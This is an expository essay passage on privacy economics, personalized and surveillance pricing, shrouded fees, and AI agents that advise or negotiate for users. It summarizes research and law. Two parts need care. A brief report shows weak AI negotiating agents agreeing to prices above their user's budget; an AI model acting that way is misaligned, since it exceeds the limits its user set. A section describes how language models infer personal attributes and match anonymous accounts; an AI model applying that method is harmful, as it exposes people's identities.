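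Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analyzed this *unravelling* in 1981. It depends on evidence that is free and impossible to fake, and on the insurer knowing that everyone has it. If the test costs 600 dollars, the third person would have to spend 600 to save 500, so the last two stay silent and each pay a premium of 3,500. Silence is also less damaging if many people have no test to show. A law that forbids insurers to use test results to set premiums works better than a right to silence, because insurers then can't charge people more for staying silent.

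In the three-buyer market, only the buyers who value the product least have a reason to prove their value. If they can prove that it is 1, the seller offers them a price of 1 and keeps charging everyone else 2. The seller's average revenue rises from 4/3 to 5/3, while the buyers' average gain stays at 1/3. The buyers who disclosed now get the product, but they gain nothing because they pay exactly what it is worth to them.

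### Other people's data

A predictor can also use data from similar people to learn about someone who withholds their own. The neural network that predicted card players' behavior in the first section was trained on other people's games.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models how correlations between people's data affect the price of privacy. Suppose each of two sisters would want 100 dollars to let a platform learn her spending habits exactly, and proportionally less for partial knowledge. If the platform's uncertainty is measured by variance and the sisters' habits have correlation ρ, then under the usual statistical assumptions, knowing one sister's habits removes a fraction ρ² of the uncertainty about the other's.

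If two sisters' data have a correlation of 0.9, one sister's data reveals 81 percent of what the other's would. If each values her privacy at 100 dollars, then once one has sold her data, the other has only 19 dollars' worth of privacy left and will sell for 19 dollars. When each expects the other to sell, both accept that price. Together they lose 200 dollars' worth of privacy and receive 38 dollars. If the platform values each sister's data at 60 dollars, it gains 120 dollars' worth of data, which is less than the privacy they lose. Acemoglu and colleagues show that closing a data market can leave people better off in cases like this, and that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem.

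Language models have made it easy to infer personal details, even from text that contains no obvious ones. A commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a maneuver associated with Melbourne, has probably revealed their city. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues had models guess attributes such as location, income and sex from the comments of real Reddit users. GPT-4, the best model, was right on its first guess up to 85 percent of the time.

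A later paper, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026), went from inferring attributes to establishing identity, using language models to match accounts that belonged to the same person. The models extracted identifying details from each account's posts, searched for candidates with similar details and then compared the most promising ones. In the best case, this method found 68 percent of the true matches with 90 percent of its answers correct, while the best method without language models found almost none.

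The researchers needed accounts for which they knew the right answer, for instance because a user had linked their profile on one site to their profile on another. People who link their profiles may be easier to identify than people who try to stay hidden. But leaving a form blank hides little if a person's ordinary writing reveals the same information.

### When everyone hides

Hiding can make customers worse off even when it works perfectly. *Hide and Seek* (Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman, 2012) studies a seller that may recognize returning customers. Suppose customers value a product at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100, and each can buy one unit in each of two periods. The seller has no costs and can't commit to its second-period price.

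If the seller recognizes past customers, buying early reveals a high value and leads to a higher price next time. Customers who foresee this wait for a lower price, so the seller has to make the first price low. Its best plan is to charge 30 dollars in the first period, when everyone with a value of 60 or more buys. In the second period, it charges those customers 60 and everyone else 30. A customer with a value of exactly 60 gains 30 whether they buy in both periods or wait for the second.

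Now suppose customers can hide their past purchases for free. Hiding would save each returning customer 30 dollars, so they all do it. The seller can no longer tell the two groups apart, and it charges everyone 50 dollars in both periods.

| | Seller's average per customer | Customers' average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seller recognizes past customers | 45 | 32.50 |
| Everyone hides for free | 50 | 25 |
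| Seller recognizes customers who don't look ahead | 57 | 22 |

When all customers hide, everyone who values the product at more than 30 dollars loses, even though each of them has a good reason to hide. Conitzer and colleagues found that making anonymity more expensive can therefore help customers, but only up to a point.

The last row matters more for a weaker reasoner because it applies the same arithmetic to customers who buy whenever the price is below their value, without foreseeing that buying now means a higher price later. The seller charges them about 57 in the first period. In the second, it charges 57 again to those who bought and 29 to the rest. These customers do better if everyone hides. Being recognized benefits only customers who can get a lower first price in exchange.

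### Choosing what to reveal

*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2023) models customers who choose what to prove about themselves. For a single purchase that customers value at amounts again spread evenly between 0 and 100 dollars, the price is 50 dollars if nobody discloses anything, and customers gain an average of 12.50 dollars.

Customers don't benefit from a choice between revealing exactly how much they value a product and revealing nothing, because the seller charges those who reveal their value that full amount. Suppose instead customers can prove their value lies in some range. Those with values between 25 and 50 prove that, and the seller's best price for them is 25. Those with values between 12.50 and 25 do the same and pay 12.50, and the pattern continues for lower values.

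Customers with values above 50 stay silent and still pay 50, so nobody is worse off. The customers' average gain rises to 16.67, and the seller's from 25 to 33.33. A student card is a rough version of this, because it shows a shop that the holder belongs to a group with little money without revealing how much that particular student would pay.

When sellers compete, Ali and colleagues find that even all-or-nothing disclosure can help customers. A customer can show a more distant shop that only a low price would bring them in, and the nearer shop then has to compete with that price. In both settings, customers benefit because they control what the seller sees. They would lose that control if the seller could infer what they withheld from other data.

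### Data about mistakes

In the examples so far, buyers know what a product is worth to them. A predictor may also learn which products will look better than they are. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) calls this quality "glossiness".

In a simplified case, a platform chooses which of two monthly subscriptions to offer a user. The good one is worth 6 dollars a month and appears to be worth that much. The glossy one is worth 3 dollars but appears to be worth 8, until the user sees through it and cancels. The platform charges the apparent value. Over a year, it earns 72 dollars from the good subscription, or 8 dollars from the glossy one for each month before the user cancels. The platform therefore earns more from the glossy one if the user takes longer than nine months to cancel, and the user loses 5 dollars for each month they stay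 subscribed.

In the full model, users also benefit from the platform's knowledge when glossiness wears off quickly, because the platform then prefers to offer them good products. They are worse off when the glossiness lasts. A larger range of products makes the manipulation worse by giving the platform more glossy ones to choose from. Withholding one's own data is a weak defense, since the platform can learn what looks attractive from how similar people reacted.

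### False and noisy data

A person who can't keep data from a predictor can try to feed it bad data, but random noise is less effective than it seems. Suppose someone browses so erratically that each click points to their true tastes only 60 percent of the time. A program that follows the majority of 101 such clicks will still be right about 98 percent of the time, because independent errors tend to cancel out. A consistent false picture is harder to correct because its errors all point the same way.

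*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how much an attacker can gain by misleading a defender that learns from its responses. A defender has one guard for two sites and loses 1 if an attack succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on site A and 1 from one on site B. The attacker knows how often the guard is at each site, but not where the guard is today. The defender doesn't know the attacker's payoffs, so it tries different schedules and learns from the attacker's responses.

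If the attacker responds honestly, the defender learns to guard A three quarters of the time. Attacking either site then gains the attacker 3/4 on average. With ties broken in the defender's favor, the attacker chooses A and the defender loses an average of 1/4. But the attacker can respond throughout as if A were worth only 1, and the defender then guards each site half the time. The attacker still chooses A and now gains 3/2 on average, while the defender loses 1/2.

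The attacker's false responses have led the defender to its maximin strategy, which it could have computed without learning anything about the attacker. Gan and colleagues proved that in security games of this type, one of the attacker's best lies always has this effect. The defender still gets at least the payoff that its maximin strategy guarantees, but it gains nothing from having studied the attacker.

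A liar has to behave consistently with the lie for as long as the game lasts. Suppose the product in the three-buyer example sells for 2 every week, and a customer who values it at 3 pretends to value it at 1. If the seller lowers this customer's price to 1 after four refusals, the customer has missed gains totaling 4 and needs four weeks at the lower price to recover them. The customer can never again buy at 2 without revealing the lie.

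A learner that expects lies can also make them unprofitable. In the guard example, the defender can announce that whenever it learns that an even split is best, it will guard B only 49 percent of the time. An attacker pretending that the sites are equally valuable must then attack B, the less guarded site, to keep up the pretense. This earns it 0.51 on average, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest. False data therefore works best against a predictor that assumes its data is true.

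### Restricting what sellers may do with data

Buyers who withhold data or lie must each still outwit the seller alone. A rule about how sellers may *use* data protects people even if a seller learned about them from someone else's data. American lawmakers usually call setting prices with personal data "surveillance pricing", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counted over 100 bills on data-driven pricing in 2026 by August. The description of the main laws below is based on Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* and Smalley's report.

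| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Sellers must disclose prices that an algorithm set using personal data | In force since November 10, 2025 |
| Maryland | Large food stores and delivery services may not use personal data to charge someone more for untaxed food | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut | Ban for retailers and delivery services; other businesses must disclose online price increases | Takes effect July 1, 2027 |
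| New Jersey | Ban for groceries and household supplies | Takes effect August 1, 2027 |
| Seattle | Ban | Signed October 2026 |
| New York City | Ban for most goods and services | Passed by the council on November 12, 2026; takes effect one year after becoming law |

All the state bans have exceptions, mostly for discounts and loyalty programs. New York's legislature passed a broader statewide ban in June 2026, but the governor hadn't signed it by mid-November. Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* reports that Colorado's governor vetoed a ban on personalized prices and wages, and that a California bill passed both houses but missed the deadline for a final vote.

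Disclosure is the milder approach. New York requires the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", but a shopper can't tell from it whether the price is higher or lower than other people's. The FTC says it lacks the authority to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances, and in August 2026 it proposed a policy that would also rely on disclosure. The FTC suggests that informed shoppers might use a private browsing session or avoid such retailers. That helps if another shop sells the same thing at a reasonable price, but a shopper with no good alternative only learns why the price is high.

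A ban on higher prices can fail if it still allows discounts. In the three-buyer example, a seller could set a list price of 3 and use personal data to send some buyers coupons worth 1 and others coupons worth 2. Nobody would pay more than the list price, but the seller would still take the whole gain. Maryland's law allows many promotional offers and lets stores offer special prices to customers who consent to provide their data. The consent exception could bring back unravelling, since a store may take a refusal as a sign that the customer can pay more. Consumer Reports criticized the law for its "industry-friendly loopholes".

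New York City's bill defines permitted discounts more narrowly. A loyalty program can reward past purchases but can't combine that history with other personal data. Customers have to claim a veteran's or senior discount themselves, and businesses can't infer who qualifies.

Critics worry that strict rules will end discounts that people like. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026) reports that the governor gave this as a reason for his veto, and the technology trade group NetChoice (2026) made the same objection to the New York City bill. The three-buyer example gives them some support. At a single price of 2, buyers who value the product at 1 go without it, and a ban rules out the grouping that would have doubled the buyers' total gain. But the ban also rules out perfect prediction, which a seller would choose if allowed.

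These rules are hard to enforce because shoppers normally see only their own price. The New York City bill would let shoppers ask which personal data a business considered in setting a price and how the business used it. Businesses would face fines of up to $1,000 per violation.

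## Why does competition not protect naive consumers?

A seller can profit from predicting that some customers will overlook a charge, even if it knows nothing about any individual customer. A ban on personalized prices doesn't help, because the seller offers everyone the same terms. Customers might still hope a rival will point out the charge to win their business.

Competition does protect people from some mistakes. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who thinks that eating an apple will save their life and so values one at $10 million. If many farms sell apples, this person pays the same price as everyone else. But if the person thinks only one farm's apples will save them, that farm can charge them a fortune.

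Many products have a *shrouded attribute*, a cost or feature that the seller leaves hard to notice when the buyer chooses. Printer ink is a standard example. Laibson found a Hewlett-Packard printer for $29.99, including the first cartridges. Printing 500 pages a month for four years, at ten cents a page, would cost another $2,400. In one survey, only 3 percent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

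### A bank account with a hidden fee

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) examines when a competitor would have a reason to expose a hidden charge. One of its examples is the fee a bank charges when a customer's balance falls below a minimum.

Suppose accounts cost nothing to provide and the fee can be at most $20, because the law caps it or because customers would leave if it were higher. Half the customers are naive and ignore the fee when they choose a bank. The other half are informed. They expect the fee and can avoid it by watching their balance, which takes $5 worth of effort.

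1. Customers can't see the fee when they choose, so a bank gains no customers by lowering it. Every bank charges $20, and informed customers make the effort to avoid it.
2. Half the customers pay, so the fee brings in an average of $10 per account.
3. Banks compete on the price that everyone sees, which is the price of opening an account. They keep cutting it until they break even, which means paying each new customer $10.

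A naive customer receives $10 and pays $20, a net loss of $10, while an informed customer receives $10 and spends $5 worth of effort, a net gain of $5.

Suppose a rival explains the fee to everyone and offers a free account with no fees and no welcome payment. A naive customer who hears this would break even by switching but come out $5 ahead by staying with their old bank and avoiding the fee, so they stay. To win these customers over, the rival would have to pay them $5 each, which it could not earn back.

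The same reasoning gives the general condition for hiding. Let α be the share of naive customers, F the highest possible fee and e the effort of avoiding it. Competition raises the welcome payment to αF, so an informed customer gains αF − e. A bank that charges only its costs offers a gain of zero. Customers who understand the fee therefore prefer the bank that hides it when αF > e, or

α > e/F.

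In the example, e/F is 5/20, so hiding survives if more than 25 percent of customers are naive. The number of competing banks doesn't appear in the condition. (For some shares above the threshold, there can also be an equilibrium in which banks disclose the fee.)

| Share of naive customers | Payment for opening an account | Fee | Naive customer's result | Informed customer's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
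| 90% | 18 | 20, hidden | −2 | +13 |
| 50% | 10 | 20, hidden | −10 | +5 |
| 30% | 6 | 20, hidden | −14 | +1 |
| 20% | 5 | 5, disclosed | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the fee is low enough that avoiding it isn't worth the effort, so everyone pays it and gets the same amount back.

A campaign that reduces the naive share from 50 to 30 percent helps the people it reaches, but it increases the loss of those it misses from $10 to $14, because welcome payments shrink when fewer people pay the fee. The campaign helps everyone only if it pushes the naive share below 25 percent.

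### The curse of debiasing

Gabaix and Laibson use the term *curse of debiasing* for the fact that customers become less profitable once they understand the fee, even for the bank that explained it. Explaining the fee helps the customer, but no bank can profit from doing so.

When half the customers are naive, each naive customer's $10 loss funds an informed customer's welcome payment. The informed customer keeps $5 of it, and the other $5 offsets the effort of avoiding the fee. That effort is a waste, since the bank could provide the service it charges for at no cost. The bank would like to turn informed customers away, but it can't tell them apart from the naive ones.

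Customers who reasoned like the insurer in the previous section would assume that a hidden fee was high, so the bank would gain nothing by hiding it. But naive customers don't think about the fee at all, so they conclude nothing when the advertisement omits it.

### What the result depends on

Naive customers subsidize others only if some customers can avoid the fee. If nobody could avoid it, every customer would pay $20 and competition would return the full $20 to each of them. This would do no harm as long as everyone wanted an account anyway. But an overlooked charge can also lead people to buy things they would otherwise go without. Someone who buys a cheap printer without thinking about the price of ink, for example, may be better off without a printer.

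The result also changes if customers learn. Suppose the fee can occur every month for a year, avoiding it takes $5 worth of effort each month, and naive customers pay it for six months before they catch on. A naive customer now pays $120 in fees, while avoiding the fee all year takes an informed customer $60 worth of effort. Firms keep hiding the fee only if more than 60/120, or half, of new customers are naive, compared with a quarter when customers don't learn. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay less in such fees the longer they have had their accounts. But new customers keep arriving, and banks can invent new charges.

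Finally, banks must be unable to identify naive customers. If every bank could identify them, competition would raise their welcome payment to $20, and they would break even. If only one bank could identify them, it could offer each one slightly more than $10 and keep nearly $10 in profit. Better prediction therefore hurts naive customers most when only one seller has it. Laibson describes a 2018 study by Ru and Schoar, which found that American credit-card companies target less educated customers with lower introductory interest rates and much higher late fees.

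### Why worse products can be safer to sell

Competition returns the money from hidden charges only if sellers can keep lowering the visible price, and often they can't. In *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka point out that a generous offer attracts people who have no use for the product. Someone who doesn't need a bank account could open one, collect the $10, spend $5 worth of effort avoiding the fee and come out $5 ahead. If enough people do this, banks won't pay new customers more than $5. They then earn an average of $5 per ordinary customer, and naive customers lose $15 instead of $10.

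*Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) found that a floor on the visible price favors bad products. In its main model, buyers can't avoid the hidden charge. Suppose a product costs $10 to supply, its visible price can't go below zero, the hidden charge is capped at $20, and all customers are naive. Sellers give the product away and collect $20 later, so they make $10 per customer.

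A seller that explains the charges can win all 100 customers, but it can't charge them more than the product is worth to them.

| Product's value to a customer | Profit from explaining | Two sellers, each earning $500 by hiding | Ten sellers, each earning $100 by hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 | $400 | Nobody explains | A seller explains |
| $8 | −$200 | Nobody explains | Nobody explains |

With ten sellers, competition protects buyers of the product worth $14. One seller gains by explaining the charges, and the total price then falls to the cost of $10. But however many sellers there are, none gains by explaining the charges on the product worth $8, because no informed customer would buy it at a price that covers its cost. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that if an industry attracts many firms and they all still hide their charges, its product is probably a waste of money.

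Introducing a better product can leave naive customers worse off. Suppose another product is also worth $14 but costs only $5 to supply, and competing sellers offer it openly at that price. Naive customers still choose the first product because it looks free. None of its ten sellers now gains by explaining the charges, because informed customers would switch to the better product, which sells at no profit. Naive customers therefore pay $20 for something worth $14 and lose $6 each, whereas without the better product they would have paid $10 and gained $4.

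Heidhues and colleagues apply this to mutual funds. Informed investors buy cheap index funds, while naive ones buy actively managed funds and overlook the yearly fees. American law prevents funds from offering discounts to new investors, which creates a price floor. In the model, a company that specializes in index funds gains by warning the public only if its cost advantage in those funds is worth more than its share of the profits from managed ones.

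### When competition does stop exploitation

Laibson and Yariv (2007), however, proved in *Safety in Markets* that competitive markets prevent *money pumps*, which are series of trades that leave someone with strictly less than they started with. People whose preferences change over time could otherwise fall into one, because they may pay to make a trade and later pay to undo it. The result holds even if people are wrong about how they will behave in the future.

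Laibson illustrates this with someone who has 3, 2 and 1 units of food for the next three days. Each day, this person gives every later day half as much weight as the current day. On day 1, they value days 2 and 3 equally, so they want to even out the food for those days and expect to stick to that plan. But on day 2, they want to eat more right away.

| Food on days 1, 2 and 3 | One trader | Competing traders |
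|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A lone trader can set terms that the person only just accepts and keep some of the food from each trade. After two trades, the person has less food for every day than they started with. Competing traders undercut one another until they exchange one unit for one unit, so the person loses no food by changing their mind.

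Competition doesn't make the person's choices good ones, though. If they start with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, they expect on day 1 to end up with 3, 1.5 and 1.5, which they would prefer. Instead, they trade their way to 3, 2 and 1. The total is the same and no trader has gained, but even by their day 1 standards, they would have been better off keeping what they had.

This result is compatible with the hidden bank fee because sellers compete only on the terms that customers compare. In the food example, the person sees every term of each trade, so a rival can win them with a better rate. The person is wrong only about what they will want later. In the bank example, naive customers don't compare fees, so a bank can't attract them with a lower one. Competition removes the sellers' profits in both cases, but the banks return the fee money to all customers, although only the naive ones paid it.

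The theorem assumes that how much people enjoy consumption on one day doesn't depend on what they consume on other days. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), an earlier version, adds that money pumps become possible again if trading is costly, but only for people who are wrong about their own future behavior.

### What happens when sellers hide or show a charge

On eBay, a seller can split the price between the winning bid and a shipping charge. If bidders were fully attentive, raising shipping by a dollar would lower the winning bid by a dollar. To test this, Hossain and Morgan ran 80 auctions of music CDs and video games in *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*. They varied the shipping charge and the opening bid but kept their sum fixed. In the comparison Laibson reports, the seller received $7.54 with free shipping and a total of $10.14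 with a $3.99 shipping charge.

Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, also varied how visible the shipping charge was. According to Laibson, they ran 76 iPod auctions, some with the charge at the top of the auction page and others with it only at checkout. Each extra dollar of shipping raised the seller's total revenue by an estimated $1.13 when hidden and $0.66 when visible. Hossain and Morgan (2006) had earlier found that the effect disappeared once bidders could plainly see the charge.

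However, Laibson's figures imply that sellers earned more by showing a shipping charge rather than hiding it if the charge was below about $15, possibly because some bidders assume the worst about a charge they can't see, as informed customers do in Gabaix and Laibson's model.

The ticket resale site StubHub ran a much larger test in August 2015, which *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyzes. The site had been showing prices with all fees included. For ten days, it randomly assigned half of its several million American visitors to see the fees, about 15 percent of the ticket price, only at checkout.

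Visitors who saw the fees late spent about 21 percent more on average than those who saw them earlier. They were 14.1 percent more likely to buy at least once, and those who bought also spent 5.4 percent more, partly because they chose better seats. The fees did deter many of them at checkout, where only 18.5 percent of those who got there completed the purchase, compared with 33.4 percent in the other group. Sales still rose because many more of them had reached checkout.

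Experience helped only a little. Among visitors who had recently been to the site at least ten times, showing fees late still raised spending by about 15 percent. Frequent visitors may also differ from others in ways such as income, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning.

After the experiment, StubHub switched the whole site to showing fees only at checkout. It had shown full prices upfront for over a year, as an honest rival would, and found that it could earn more by hiding the fees until later. However, the fees were mandatory, so this isn't a direct test of Gabaix and Laibson's model, in which informed customers can avoid the charge. The experiment also measured what people bought, not whether they regretted it.

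Revealing fees late doesn't raise sales everywhere. Blake and colleagues discuss a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema chain that revealed its surcharge for 3D films only at checkout. More customers began a purchase, but more of them also abandoned it, and the two effects canceled out.

### Capping charges and disclosing them

If sellers won't expose hidden charges, a regulator can cap them or require sellers to disclose them. A common objection to caps is that sellers will recover the lost revenue elsewhere. In the bank example, suppose a law cuts the maximum fee from $20 to $12. With half the customers naive, the welcome payment falls from $10 to $6, so naive customers lose $6 instead of $10 and gain only half of the $8 fee cut. But if banks hold the welcome payment at $5 to deter people who open accounts just to collect it, naive customers' loss falls by the full $8,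 from $15 to $7.

In 2009, an American law, the Credit CARD Act, restricted late fees and fees for exceeding the credit limit on consumer cards but not on small-business cards. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues compared the two kinds of card in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), using data on 160 million accounts. They estimated that the limits on fees lowered the yearly cost of borrowing by 1.6 percent of the average balance, and by more than 5.3 percent for people with poor credit scores. They found no sign that card companies raised interest charges or lent less to compensate. If a price floor had been protecting the companies' profits, one would expect no such response.

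The same law required card statements to show how much a customer would save by paying off the balance in three years instead of making minimum payments. Slightly more people began paying the three-year amount, but Agarwal and colleagues found no change in total payments. The caps on fees helped customers far more than this disclosure did.

Disclosure is more likely to work when it changes the price that people compare. Since May 2025, an FTC rule has required American sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include mandatory fees in the prices they advertise. A broader California law has banned leaving mandatory fees out of advertised prices since July 2024. These rules cover ticket fees like StubHub's.

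They don't cover charges that a customer can avoid, such as the fee for a low bank balance or the cost of printer ink. Gabaix and Laibson note that a printer maker could state the cost of ink per page, but no single number sums up the thousands of services for which a bank may charge. Printing the terms in larger type probably wouldn't help.

### What an AI shopping assistant could change

An AI assistant that reads the terms before its user chooses a bank could turn naive customers into informed ones at little cost. If the assistant only explains the fee, customers still have to spend $5 worth of effort to avoid it. In that case, banks stop hiding the fee once fewer than 25 percent of customers remain naive.

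But an assistant might also watch the user's balance and move money in time to avoid the fee. Suppose this reduces the effort of avoiding the fee to $1. Banks then keep hiding the fee as long as more than 1/20, or 5 percent, of customers are naive. If 90 percent of customers have such an assistant and the rest are naive, banks keep the fee at $20 and pay $2 for each new account. Customers with an assistant gain $1 each, and those without one lose $18. The assistant makes the fee so easy to avoid that its users have no reason to switch to a bank that doesn't charge it.

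## Can an AI adviser or delegate close the gap?

A weaker reasoner may want an AI assistant to help it bargain with a counterpart who predicts well, which is harder than a chore the user could do alone, such as avoiding a bank fee. An *adviser* recommends a move and leaves the decision to the user, while a *delegate* makes the offers and accepts the deal itself.

An AI adviser or delegate can compute a maximin strategy in seconds, remember thousands of earlier offers and read terms that a tired person would skip. A delegate can also keep to a limit that its user would abandon under pressure, which makes it a form of commitment.

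These strengths are less dependable than they sound. In Foster's tests, language models often worked out the right mixed strategy but then made the predictable choice. Predicting the other side may not help much either. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gave AI negotiators accurate information about what their partners wanted. This changed the results only modestly, and often in the partner's favor, because the models didn't use what they knew to make favorable trades.

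An AI agent can miss a better price even though it doesn't get tired. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma tested eight language models in a simulated shop. The models were less likely to choose the lowest unit price when the instructions were vague and looking up product details carried an artificial cost.

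### Advice that users override

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared advice with delegation directly. In groups of three, 243 people traded colored chips, with each color worth a different amount to each player. Everyone played one game with an adviser, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and one with a delegate. The same language model powered all three, and players could ignore it on any turn.

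Asked which they would use again, 44 percent chose the adviser and 19 percent the delegate. But only the delegate seemed to raise the groups' gains, from about 54 to 62 percent of the maximum possible. With the adviser, groups did no better than earlier groups without AI. (The delegate's effect is only suggestive, because it isn't statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help.)

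The adviser's suggestions were good, but many never reached the other players. Users wrote 45 percent of their proposals without the adviser. They changed 29 percent of the proposals they asked it for, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Users had only 60 seconds per turn, and the model took about ten seconds to respond, so people with more time might take more advice. One compromise is a delegate that acts unless the user vetoes the action within a short period.

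Accurate advice can even leave someone worse off. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model shoppers who give too much weight to whichever stands out more, price or quality. Suppose a shopper chooses between a good coat, worth $100 to them and priced at $70, and a plain one, worth $60 and priced at $44. They buy the good coat and gain $30. Competition after AI assistants arrive then lowers the prices to $66 and $32. The assistant correctly ranks the good coat first, since it now offers a gain of $34. But the shopper focuses on the plain coat's price, which is less than half the other's, and buys it for a gain of only $28. A delegate that chose for the shopper would have bought the good coat.

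### Project Deal

The AI company Anthropic tested what happens when people's delegates differ in ability. In December 2025, 69 employees in its San Francisco office each received a budget of $100. In interviews of under ten minutes, they told the company's AI model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then listed goods, haggled and closed deals without human involvement. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

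Anthropic secretly ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, including the only one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

Participants with Opus closed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the same item, Opus earned an estimated $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The median price was $12, so each effect was about a fifth of a typical price. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same person for $38.

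The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. They also ranked their results from the four markets without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. An ordinary customer would have even less evidence, because they would see only one result.

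Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Sellers who gave that instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who gave it didn't pay less.

The participants in this small pilot were volunteers from the company that makes the models, and they traded mostly cheap goods with colleagues. Of the 69 participants, 52 finished the survey. Anthropic notes that the price effects may be overstated if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Nobody traded without an AI, so the experiment can't show whether the agents did better than their owners would have.

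The price estimates also suggest why people might overspend on better agents. The table adds the seller's and buyer's effects together, as Anthropic's statistical model does.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price compared with two Haiku agents |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Haiku | $2.68 higher |
| Haiku | Opus | $2.45 lower |
| Opus | Opus | $0.23 higher |

Each side gains about $2.50 per trade by upgrading to a better model, whichever model the other side uses. If both upgrade, the price barely changes, and both have paid for the upgrade.

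### Better models or better instructions?

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which AI agents haggled over real cars, electronics and homes. In the baseline, both sides used the same strong model, DeepSeek-R1. Compared with that baseline, buyers who used a weaker model against DeepSeek-R1 paid 1 to 2 percent more, or up to $600 on a $30,000 car, and sellers who did so earned 7 to 14 percent less.

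Weak agents also broke their instructions. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed to prices above its budget in nearly 12 percent of cases, compared with under 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1. These models are now old, but a newer study of supply contracts, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), found that more capable models captured more of the available gains and were better at avoiding contracts that were worse for them than no deal.

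However, Imas, Lee and Misra found in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) that the model made little difference and the instructions mattered a lot. Participants wrote instructions for agents that haggled over a used Toyota. The seller could sell elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, leaving $4,000 to divide. Everyone had the same goal and could test their instructions before submitting them.

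The results varied at least as much as when people haggled for themselves. The writers' traits, such as gender and personality, explained about 17 percent of the variation, even though the agents had no information about these traits. Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an agent to pursue what one wants "machine fluency."

The two experiments gave participants different jobs, which may explain their conflicting results. In Project Deal, Claude turned a short interview into instructions, so participants had little chance to make the strategy better or worse. In the used-car experiment, participants had to supply the strategy themselves. If so, weaker reasoners should prefer an agent that needs few instructions, because they are likely to write a poor strategy.

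### Does the gap simply move?

If both sides delegate, a gap between people can become a gap between their agents, and the people at a disadvantage may not notice. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of such a gap: whether someone has an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. A large company might have thousands of agents running in parallel while a customer has one. Customers who can afford only a basic service would face better agents in every negotiation.

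Agents could also narrow existing gaps. Wealthy people already have lawyers, brokers and assistants, and a cheap agent could do some of that work for everyone else. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could shift power from online platforms to their users. An agent can compare prices across many sites, challenge unfair charges and cancel subscriptions, which makes it easier to leave a platform that treats its users badly.

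Which of these effects is stronger probably depends on the kind of market. If ten shops post prices for the same kettle, an agent that can compare all ten will find the lowest price, even if every shop has a cleverer agent. But if a buyer and a seller haggle over one car, how good a deal the buyer gets depends on how their agent compares with the seller's. Cheap agents should therefore help most where customers can choose among many sellers with public prices.

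But agents don't always compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for competing businesses. Every model tested strongly favored the first proposal it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. A user can counter this by telling the agent to collect several offers before accepting any.

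Many websites also block a customer's agent as they would any other bot, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its agent's access. According to Pattison and colleagues, a preliminary ruling in that case suggests that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. The agent would have to identify itself, and platforms could restrict it only as far as necessary to prevent concrete harm.

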